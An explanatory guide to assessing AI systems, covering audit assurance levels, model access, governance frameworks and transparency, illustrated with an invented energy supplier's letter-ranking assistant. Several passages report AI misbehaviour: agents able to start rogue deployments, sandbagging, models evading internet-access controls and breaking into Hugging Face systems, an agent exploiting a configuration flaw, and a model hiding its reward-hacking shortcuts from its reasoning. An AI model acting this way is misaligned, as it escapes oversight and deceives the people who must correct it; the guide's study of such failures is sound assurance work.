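Auditors take less on trust at each higher level. At AAL-1, they accept most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is deceiving them. At AAL-3, the assumptions are that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even if a well-funded company is determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

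They estimate, very loosely, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group could include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best available. AAL-2 seems a sensible goal because its cost is small relative to a frontier developer's budget and it is the lowest level at which auditors check whether a company does what its documents describe.

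### Progress towards AAL-2

Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models carrying out sabotage. It read the unredacted drafts and obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation.

METR has since had deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that their AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could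 not have made them highly robust.

The closest published work to an AAL-2 audit is probably METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The duration and the interviews fit AAL-2, but METR was only estimating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. An AAL-2 audit would also test safeguards and check whether staff follow the company's release procedures. Other auditors may have completed a full AAL-2 audit, possibly without publishing it. Miles Brundage explained in *The Launch of AVERI* that his think tank, AVERI, had pilots planned.

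METR's assessment also shows that good access doesn't guarantee a confident answer. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. METR explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too.

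### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an assessor sends inputs to a system and sees the outputs. A single example is enough to prove that the system can do something harmful, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it cannot. A model may fail a dangerous task only because the assessor worded the request badly, or because a filter blocked an answer that a more skilled attacker would have obtained.

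As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Even for AAL-1, Brundage and colleagues ask for more, including the model's written reasoning and the ability to turn filters off. Running the same tests with the filters on and off shows how much of a system's safety depends on them.

With grey-box access, the assessor might also see some of the model's internal activity and samples of its training and testing logs, and can remove every safeguard. The assessor can use the logs to repeat the company's own evaluations and find out whether it reported only the favourable ones. Internal activity can help expose "sandbagging", when a model performs worse on a test than it is able to.

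White-box access lets an assessor inspect all of the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain the model. Retraining is useful because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the knowledge. If a little extra training brings it out, anyone who stole the weights could do the same. Assessors can also search the model's internals for behaviour that their test inputs didn't trigger. The tools for this are still imperfect, so a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out such behaviour.

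The access an assessor needs depends on the claim being assessed. Black-box testing can establish how often the hardship assistant misranks ordinary letters, given enough letters. Assessors need access to a model's internals to evaluate claims about how it would behave in situations that nobody thought to test. Every assurance report should therefore state what access the assessor had.

### Documents and interviews

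Even with complete access to a model, an assessor cannot learn who can overrule the safety team or what the company did after its last incident. Documents can also expose errors that no test of a model would find. METR's (2026) original review of the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

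Later that year METR read the private version of Anthropic's August report, along with extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Assessors use interviews to check the documents. Suppose three of the energy supplier's employees, interviewed separately, all mention that on Mondays they only skim the last fifty of the top 200 letters. The assessor has then found a weakness in the main human safeguard that neither the written procedure nor any test of the language model would have revealed.

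### Protecting confidential material

Developers object that deep access endangers their trade secrets and model weights. Every outsider who learns how a company trains its models could leak that information, and an auditor who works for several rivals could unintentionally carry ideas between them. Stolen weights would be worse, because the developer could never get them back.

Other industries manage similar risks. Companies negotiating a merger put sensitive records in a "clean room", an isolated space or computer system where a few people can study them without taking them away. They then stay out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

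METR's work at Anthropic is an example of on-site review. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that shields data from the rest of the machine. The developer loads the model, the assessor loads the tests, and neither sees what the other has supplied. This protects the assessor too, since a developer that knew the tests could train its model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried the method with software from OpenMined, but as of January 2026 they had used it only on small systems that were not in production.

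Assessors also need their own defences. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see that model's output. Its staff log their mistakes and near-misses. These measures contributed to a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common security credential. Type I covers only the design of an organisation's controls at one date, not whether they work over time.

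These safeguards resolve most of the objection about weights, because an assessor can run nearly any test on the developer's computers without holding a copy. Trade secrets are harder to protect, since people cannot forget what they have learned. In practice, much of the dispute is about what assessors may publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) recounts Reuters' finding that the two companies had sought control over evaluators' publications, citing the need to protect confidential information.

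In the October assessment, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. In the earlier four-company pilot, according to METR, any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Such terms make companies more willing to give assessors access, and some secrets deserve protection. But readers must trust the assessor's judgement because they can't examine the evidence themselves. As a partial remedy at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that receives the unredacted report and can inspect the audit itself.

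### Assurance for a bought model

The energy supplier is unlikely to get such access to the language model it buys. Brundage and colleagues designed their levels for developers, so the supplier shouldn't claim an AAL for its assistant. They add that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. This is right for claims about hidden properties, such as whether someone has planted a phrase in the training data that changes the model's behaviour, but too strict for claims about the supplier's own letters, because the supplier can measure those results directly.

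If an assessor tests the assistant on *n* letters from households on medical equipment and finds no dangerous rankings, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because at a higher rate the chance of seeing no errors would be under 5%. Finding no errors in 300 letters would put the rate below about 1%, or roughly one household a year. At 125 such letters a year, the test would use almost two and a half years of records. The calculation assumes that the model stays the same and that future letters resemble past ones, so it doesn't cover attackers, who choose their words deliberately.

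The assessor can also change one detail at a time, for example by rewriting a desperate letter in a calm tone while keeping the medical facts. If the letter's rank drops sharply, the assistant is responding to tone. This test requires no access to the model's internals, and the supplier can give the assessor full access to everything else, including its instructions to the model, scoring software, logs, staff and billing system.

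The supplier can ask the developer for any independent audit reports and for a contract that fixes the model version or guarantees notice before it changes. A large customer will find this easier to negotiate than a small one. If the developer refuses, the supplier can regularly rerun a fixed set of letters to catch changes in the model's behaviour.

Even one dangerous ranking a year may be too many when a household could lose its power. The supplier can add a control that works however badly the model performs. For example, the billing system could block the disconnection of any customer with registered medical equipment until a member of staff has reviewed the account. An assessor can test that rule thoroughly because it is ordinary software under the supplier's control. Households that have not registered their equipment would still depend on the ranking.

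The final report could then give reasonable assurance that the disconnection rule works, limited assurance about the ranking of letters from unregistered households, and no assurance about how the developer trained the model.

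## Assessing governance

Governance is how an organisation decides what its AI systems may do and makes sure people act on those decisions. An assessor can usually collect the relevant documents within days, but checking whether they describe what staff actually do takes longer and requires most of the effort.

### What the assessor examines

Each system needs a named owner, one person who answers for its results and has the authority to stop it. At the invented energy supplier, naming "the customer service team" as the owner of the hardship assistant would not be enough, because nobody in particular would have to act if the ranking failed on a Friday evening.

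The owner also needs to know the organisation's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it will accept. The risk appetite statement should be specific enough for staff to apply, such as "no household on medical equipment may lose power because of a ranking error" rather than "we have a low appetite for AI risk". It doesn't have to be about AI. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) tells its examiners that banks need no separate risk appetite for AI, because AI affects risks that banks already manage, such as operational and credit risk.

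*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how lists of technology risks should feed into the overall risk profile that senior leaders use. An assessor can test this by following one entry up to the board. If "vulnerable customer ranked too low" has become "IT risk: amber" by then, the directors can't judge whether to accept the risk.

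Policies should be specific enough for an assessor to tell when someone has broken them. They should state who may approve what, on what evidence, and whom staff should tell when they disagree or see something going wrong. For a bought model, the assessor checks whether the contract requires the developer to give notice of changes and failures. Training records show that staff attended a course, but asking the person who approves model updates to explain a test report is a better check of competence. Board minutes that record four AI reports in a year but no questions suggest that the directors provide little oversight.

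NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers ready-made criteria for assessing incident handling. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general.) The three agencies set out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, but most would also suit the energy supplier. The assessor could check the supplier's file on its last incident for who noticed the problem, when someone stopped the messages, whether staff kept the evidence, and who told the affected customers.

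Responsibility for incidents is often unclear when several companies are involved. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the duties of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until then, the supplier's contract has to specify who must notify whom of an incident.

### ISO/IEC 42001

Organisations can base these arrangements on existing standards and frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, names the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as influences.

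ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The standard has the same clause structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company can combine them.

| Clause | Subject | What an assessor might ask the invented supplier |
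|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | Does the management system cover the hardship assistant? |
| 5 | Leadership | Which director answers for the AI policy? |
| 6 | Planning | How did the team assess the risk to households on medical equipment? |
| 7 | Support | Can the person who approves updates interpret the tests? |
| 8 | Operation | Do staff carry out the planned reviews? |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | What did the last internal audit find? |
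| 10 | Improvement | Did anyone fix the cause of the last failure? |

Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives. According to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, an online summary, the objectives concern policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List* explains that an organisation selects the controls that fit its risks and justifies any exclusions in a "Statement of Applicability". An assessor should read this statement early because it shows which controls the organisation left out. If the energy supplier had excluded the third-party controls because it built the assistant itself, it would have overlooked the language model it bought for the assistant.

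An outside body, preferably an accredited one, can certify an organisation against the standard. A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The 2023 text is still current and is now also a European standard. iTeh's catalogue entry *Information technology* (2026) lists a 2026 national edition.

### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, first released in January 2023, is voluntary, and organisations use it as a guide, not to obtain a certificate. It has four functions:

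- **Govern:** set the roles, policies and culture for managing risk.
- **Map:** establish what the system is for and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** analyse and test those risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks matter most and act on them.

For the hardship assistant, the supplier would identify the household on medical equipment under Map, count dangerous rankings under Measure, and block automatic disconnections under Manage. Under Govern, it would decide who does each task and who checks that it was done.

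NIST added a profile for generative AI to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) in July 2024 and is now revising version 1.0. The White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the framework's updated web page. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. A company that claims to follow the framework should name the version, because an assessor using the revised text may check different things.

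### Tracing one decision

The assessor picks one important decision and follows it from request to result. Suppose the energy supplier moved to a new version of the language model in March. The assessor asks for the request, the risk assessment, the test results, the approval with any conditions, and the log showing when the new version began to rank letters. The assessor then checks whether each person who made a decision had the authority to make it and had the evidence at the time, and whether the version that went live was the one approved.

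Dates and times are especially useful because they can show whether the owner actually made the decision. If a new version went live at nine in the morning and the owner signed the approval at four that afternoon, someone else had already decided to release it.

The assessor should choose which decision to examine, because an organisation asked for an example will naturally offer one that went smoothly. A rushed or disputed decision is more informative, since people are most tempted to skip steps when they are short of time.

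### Testing design and operation

One decision shows only how the process can work, so the assessor also tests the design and operation of each important control to find out how the process usually works. A control is well designed if following it would lower the risk, and it operates if people do follow it. The OCC uses "assurance" to mean evidence that controls continue to operate.

The invented supplier's policy requires the assistant's owner to review every new version of the language model on a fixed set of past letters before it goes live. However, the supplier's software requests the model by a general name that the developer always points to its newest version. An update can therefore go live without anyone at the supplier doing anything, and the review depends on somebody reading the developer's email in time. This is a weakness in the design, however conscientious the staff are,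 and the software would be safer if it accepted only versions that the owner had approved.

To test whether updates are reviewed in practice, the assessor starts with the log of which model version ranked each letter, because a file of completed reviews wouldn't show which updates were missed. The log shows ten updates during the year. The file holds six reviews, all complete and signed before the update went live, so four updates have no review on file.

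Of the ten updates that year, four went live without the required review. The developer had sent notice of all four to an engineer who changed jobs in April, and nobody had taken over the mailbox. The unreviewed versions ranked letters for 61 working days in total, or 30,500 letters at 500 a day, about 30 of them from households on medical equipment. The ranking may have been fine throughout, but nobody at the supplier knew, because the reviews meant to check it had not been done.

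### What sampling can and cannot show

Ten updates are few enough for an assessor to check them all. An assessor who sampled only three at random would have had a one-in-six chance of picking only reviewed updates and finding nothing wrong.

Assessors have to rely on samples when a control operates frequently. Suppose the supplier's staff should check a batch of low-ranked letters on each of 250 working days, and the assessor examines the records for 25 days chosen at random. If staff had skipped the check on 25 days, the chance that the sample would miss all of them is about 6%. If they had skipped it on only five days, the chance is about 59%. A clean sample is good evidence that staff don't skip the check often, but weak evidence that they never skip it. A single missed day in the sample proves that the control sometimes fails. The assessor then has to find out why, since a check missed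 during a power cut matters less than one missed because nobody covers for staff on leave.

These calculations assume that the assessor chose the days at random and that the records are honest. A signature doesn't prove that the person who signed read the letters, so the assessor can reread a batch that staff marked as checked and compare the results. Averages can also hide a pattern, such as worse checks on Mondays. A random sample of 25 days contains about five Mondays, which may be too few to reveal the problem. If an interview suggests one, the assessor should sample more Mondays.

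### Interviewing staff separately

Separate interviews can expose disagreements that a joint meeting would hide. Suppose the assessor asks three people at the energy supplier who can switch off the assistant at a weekend. The head of customer service names the IT department, the IT manager names the assistant's owner, and the owner believes that a director has to agree first. The written policy gives the power to the owner alone. In a joint meeting, the three would probably have settled on one answer within a minute, and the assessor might have missed confusion that could delay a shutdown by hours in a real emergency.

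It helps to ask about events as well as rules. The question "What happened the last time you wanted to delay an update?" is harder to answer from the policy manual than "What is the procedure?"

An organisation under assessment should not control which of its employees speak to assessors. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee who is not pre-approved contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews "help you find your blind spots" and objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI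 responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

Interviews with pre-approved staff are still useful. But if the company chose the interviewees, their agreement with one another is weaker evidence, and the assessor should state in the report who chose them.

### Developers of the most capable models

Frontier developers make decisions with higher stakes, and some of their rules are public. Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, these companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims, as Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Since the companies write many of their own criteria, an assessor should check both whether a company follows its framework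 and whether the framework is strict enough. The assessor can compare the framework with METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists elements such as conditions for halting development, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, its governance framework commits it to documenting why the risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. An assessor could test this commitment directly by taking one released model, confirming that the document predates the release, and checking whether any of those conditions has since arisen and what the company did about it.

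Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, three bodies are involved in the decision to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The group bases its advice on one report about the model's capabilities and another about its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. An assessor would learn the most from the record of a recommendation that the leadership rejected, and would want to know why it was rejected and whether the board committee heard about it before or after the release.

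A model can cause harm without being released. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls blocking their internet access and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI's governance framework applies mainly to released models and covers internal models only in some cases.

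OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers every stage a model goes through. Before each new stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. The table is based on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
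| Internal deployment | Staff, for real work | The model's own alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

Once OpenAI's staff start using a model, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it.

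An assessor would treat this description as evidence of design. To test operation, they could use access logs to list every model that moved from one stage to the next, and match each move to a dated review, as with the energy supplier's ten updates. They should also ask what triggers the Safety Advisory Group's involvement. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group may check the decisions at each stage, but does not specify who decides when it does.

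An incident on 20 September shows why authority to stop a system needs testing as well. A research agent used a configuration flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but people also need time to decide to give that order. In a drill, an assessor could time both the decision, from alert to order, and the shutdown, from order to stop.

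OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, although it treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now.

Employees need a way to report problems that doesn't depend on the people they are reporting. At OpenAI, any employee can nominate an incident for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group resolves any disagreement. That may work well for most incidents, but an employee who thinks the group made a bad recommendation needs another route, such as the board committee. An assessor can ask a random selection of staff whether they know about the reporting channel and would use it, because a lack of reports could mean either that nothing went wrong or that staff don't trust the channel. The assessor can also follow several past reports to their outcome.

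### Whether process evidence is worth having

Critics correctly object that management-system certificates provide no direct evidence of how a product behaves. Speeki likewise notes in a guide to ISO/IEC 42001 that certification does not mean anyone has approved or validated each individual AI system.

Even a good product test covers only one version over one period, and process evidence shows whether the result will last. If the supplier's assistant passed a thorough ranking test in January, whether that result is still valid in December depends on what happened at each of the ten updates. The governance finding shows that the supplier lost track of the assistant's performance four times. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, which requires someone to be responsible for noticing when that happens.

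This is a good reason to assess governance, but evidence of a bad process is more conclusive than evidence of a good one. A missing review is strong evidence that nobody knows how the new version performs, while ten completed reviews would show only that the assistant kept passing the supplier's test. If the test's fixed set of letters contained no short, polite ones from households that rely on medical equipment, the supplier could review every update on time and miss the same dangerous error every time.

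## Assessing transparency

A transparency assessor checks what people can learn about an AI system and whether that information is true. The assessor can use a checklist to confirm that a customer notice exists, but has to compare the notice with the system to know whether it is accurate. Suppose the invented energy supplier's website promises that "our team reads every hardship letter", but staff read the top 200 of each day's 500 letters, and the rest only if the customer replies. The promise is public, but it is false for up to 300 letters a day.

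### What each audience needs

| Audience | What they need to know | How the assessor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | That software handles their case, what it does, and how to reach a person | Follow the published route as a customer would; ask customers what they understood |
| Deployer | The model's intended uses, weaknesses, test results and changes | Repeat a reported test on the deployer's own cases; compare notices of changes with version logs |
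| Assessor or regulator | The technical file, logs, raw test results and incident records | Rebuild sampled outputs; recalculate reported figures |
| Public | The system's purpose, error rates, serious incidents, and who assessed it | Compare the published summary with the confidential records |

The energy supplier does not tell customers, either on its website or in its automatic message, that software ranks their letters. The assessor shows the message to ten customers, and eight of them conclude that a member of staff has read their letter. Customers who believe this may not phone in an emergency.

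A better message would say that software has sorted the letter, that nobody has read it yet, and that anyone who depends on medical equipment should call a given number. The assessor should then call that number, preferably on a Friday evening, because if nobody answers, the new message is false too.

### Checking documents against the system

Developers usually describe a model in a model card, a short document that covers its intended use, how they tested it and how well it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet similarly describes training data. A technical file is much longer and should describe the system's design, tests and controls in enough detail for an outsider to check them.

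Model cards often omit the information assessors most want. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) describes documentation that covers performance in detail but says little about risk and accountability. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 60,000 model cards, of which only 16.8% had an ethics section. Information missing from a card may still be disclosed elsewhere. None of the 26 cards examined in *ES-Trace* had the field for carbon emissions, but the technical papers disclosed more about environmental effects. An assessor should follow a card's links before calling something undisclosed, and list the documents they read.

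Transparency also depends on when documents are published and updated. Major changes to a model rarely lead to matching changes in its documents, according to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025). Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Google published the report weeks after releasing the model, so early customers had to decide whether to use the model before they could read the report.

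The assessor checks the documents against the system and the system against the documents. They start with the technical file, pick the most important claims in it and look for the evidence. If one claim is that 95% of urgent letters reach the top band, they recalculate the figure from the raw results. If another is that the test letters are real ones from the past two years, they pull thirty and look up the originals.

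Assessors list all the system's connected databases, tools and permissions, and look for each one in the supplier's file. Only checking in this direction, from the system to the file, reveals omissions. For example, the file might describe an assistant that can send one standard message, while its access settings let it send any text to any customer. Someone reading the file would then underestimate the risk, even if every sentence in it were accurate.

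### Reconstructing individual outputs

Traceability is the ability to link an individual output to the model version, data, instructions and human decisions behind it. Good documents and management procedures don't guarantee it. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) points out that an organisation certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may still be unable to explain the basis for a particular output, because the standard does not specify a technical way to link the two.

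To test traceability, the assessor selects past outputs and tries to rebuild them. For a hardship letter, that requires:

- the letter as it arrived, and any customer data the assistant looked up
- the exact instructions to the model, the model version and its settings
- the model's raw output, and the version of the scoring software that turned it into a rank
- what staff decided, who decided it and when

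The assessor then runs the letter again. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one mismatch proves little. A better test is to run the letter twenty times and check whether the recorded score falls within the range of the new scores. The log should also keep the raw output, because a rerun is impossible if the developer has retired the old version.

The energy supplier's two logs together contain the letter, the score and the model version, but only the date connects them. The technical log that exposed the four missed reviews records the version for each request, but no customer number. The case log, which staff open when a customer complains, records the letter, the score and the staff decision, but not the version.

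On most days the date is enough to identify which version ranked a letter, because only one was in use. But on each of the ten days with an update, two versions were in use, so there are about 5,000 letters a year, or 4%, that nobody can tie to a version with certainty. A random sample of 50 letters has a 13% chance of including none of these (0.96^50 ≈ 0.13), so the assessor should deliberately sample letters from days with updates.

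Those are also the days when a new fault would first appear. Suppose a medical letter from one of them ranks 310th, and a rerun puts it near 140th on the old version and near 310th on the new one. The new version is probably at fault, but the supplier can establish this only while the developer still offers both versions. The supplier also deletes its technical log after a year, so for older complaints even the date won't help identify the version. A simple remedy is to record the version next to the score in the case log.

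### Whether an explanation is faithful

Suppose the assistant also shows staff a one-line reason for each rank, such as "asks for more time to pay; no immediate hardship". An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the output. Reading an explanation carefully isn't enough to show that it is faithful, because a language model can write a sensible reason for almost any decision.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models assessed pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed within a pair, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of cases. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable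 concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A loan officer who saw only one of the two applications would find either explanation satisfactory.

When the energy supplier's assessor rewrites desperate letters in a calm tone, they can also check whether the explanations mention tone. Suppose the assessor rewrites 400 letters and 36 cross the cut-off at two hundred, with 30 dropping below it when calm and 6 rising above it. If tone made no difference, the 36 should split roughly evenly, and chance would produce a split this lopsided less than once in ten thousand tests. If only three of the 36 explanations mention tone, the other 33 give staff reasons that leave out the cause.

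The concern is realistic for letters, since Arcuschin and colleagues also found that models' decisions depended on the formality of the writing and the applicant's proficiency in English, though the models cited neither. But their method can find only influences that a person or another language model has proposed, and a rewrite meant to change one thing may accidentally change others.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, an assessor with enough access can also alter that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the assessor inserts a serious mistake into a step and the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

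### Whether it is stable and useful

An explanation is stable if trivial changes to the input don't alter it. The assessor can test this by fixing a spelling mistake in a letter, swapping two paragraphs or running the same letter again. If the explanation changes from "no immediate hardship" to "mentions medical need", staff shouldn't rely on either. Another test is to reverse a question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that models asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes answered yes to both and argued plausibly for each. The rate reached 13% for one production model but was only 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched on. Stability is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can be wrong in the same way every time.

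Usefulness depends on the reader. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people hard science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong, and paid them for correctly judging which answers were right. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. The rates for wrong answers below were calculated from the study's published precision and recall.

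| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

People who saw reasoning traces or one-sided explanations judged answers slightly better overall than people who saw only the answer, so Palod and colleagues seem too harsh in calling both persuasive but not informative. However, the improvement came entirely from accepting more right answers, and people became no better at catching errors. With 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, a gap of five points could easily be chance, so the ranking of the methods is tentative. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports another experiment,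 with over 200 people, in which participants trusted misleading explanations of wrong answers nearly as much as honest explanations of right ones.

The hardship assistant explains its ranks to staff only so that they can catch its errors. To test whether this works, the assessor can give staff letters that experienced colleagues have already ranked, with some wrong ranks mixed in, and count how many errors staff catch with and without the explanations. If the explanations lower the count, the supplier should remove them, or replace them with the strongest reason for and against each rank.

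### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning can give an assessor evidence that its final answer leaves out. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with misleading hints and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. In 55.4% of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer, and in another 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. These percentages are rough because Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "source", which can miss a paraphrase or match by accident.

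An assessor who reads only final answers would therefore miss a lot. But Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary instead of the full reasoning, so a deployer's assessor will usually have to work with the summary.

Even full reasoning is weaker evidence if training has taught the model what not to write. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

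Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and contributed to no production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same period. If those signs track real shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in how often the model mentioned them, although one small run can't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere.

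Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An assessor should treat reasoning that openly describes a shortcut as strong evidence of a problem, but clean reasoning is only weak evidence of good behaviour until the assessor has compared it with what the model did. The assessor should also ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the reasoning, even by accident.

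Some models may also do less of their thinking in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it operate outside the usual sequential reasoning. The more a model works this way, the more assessors must rely on behavioural tests.

### How much developers disclose

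The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic measure of disclosure. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how they build their flagship models, the models themselves, and how people use them. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six. The companies could then clarify their practices.

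The average score was 40.69 out of 100.

| Group | Companies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | 15 |

Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effect. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Training on test questions inflates a model's score, so the scores a buyer reads on a model card may be too high.

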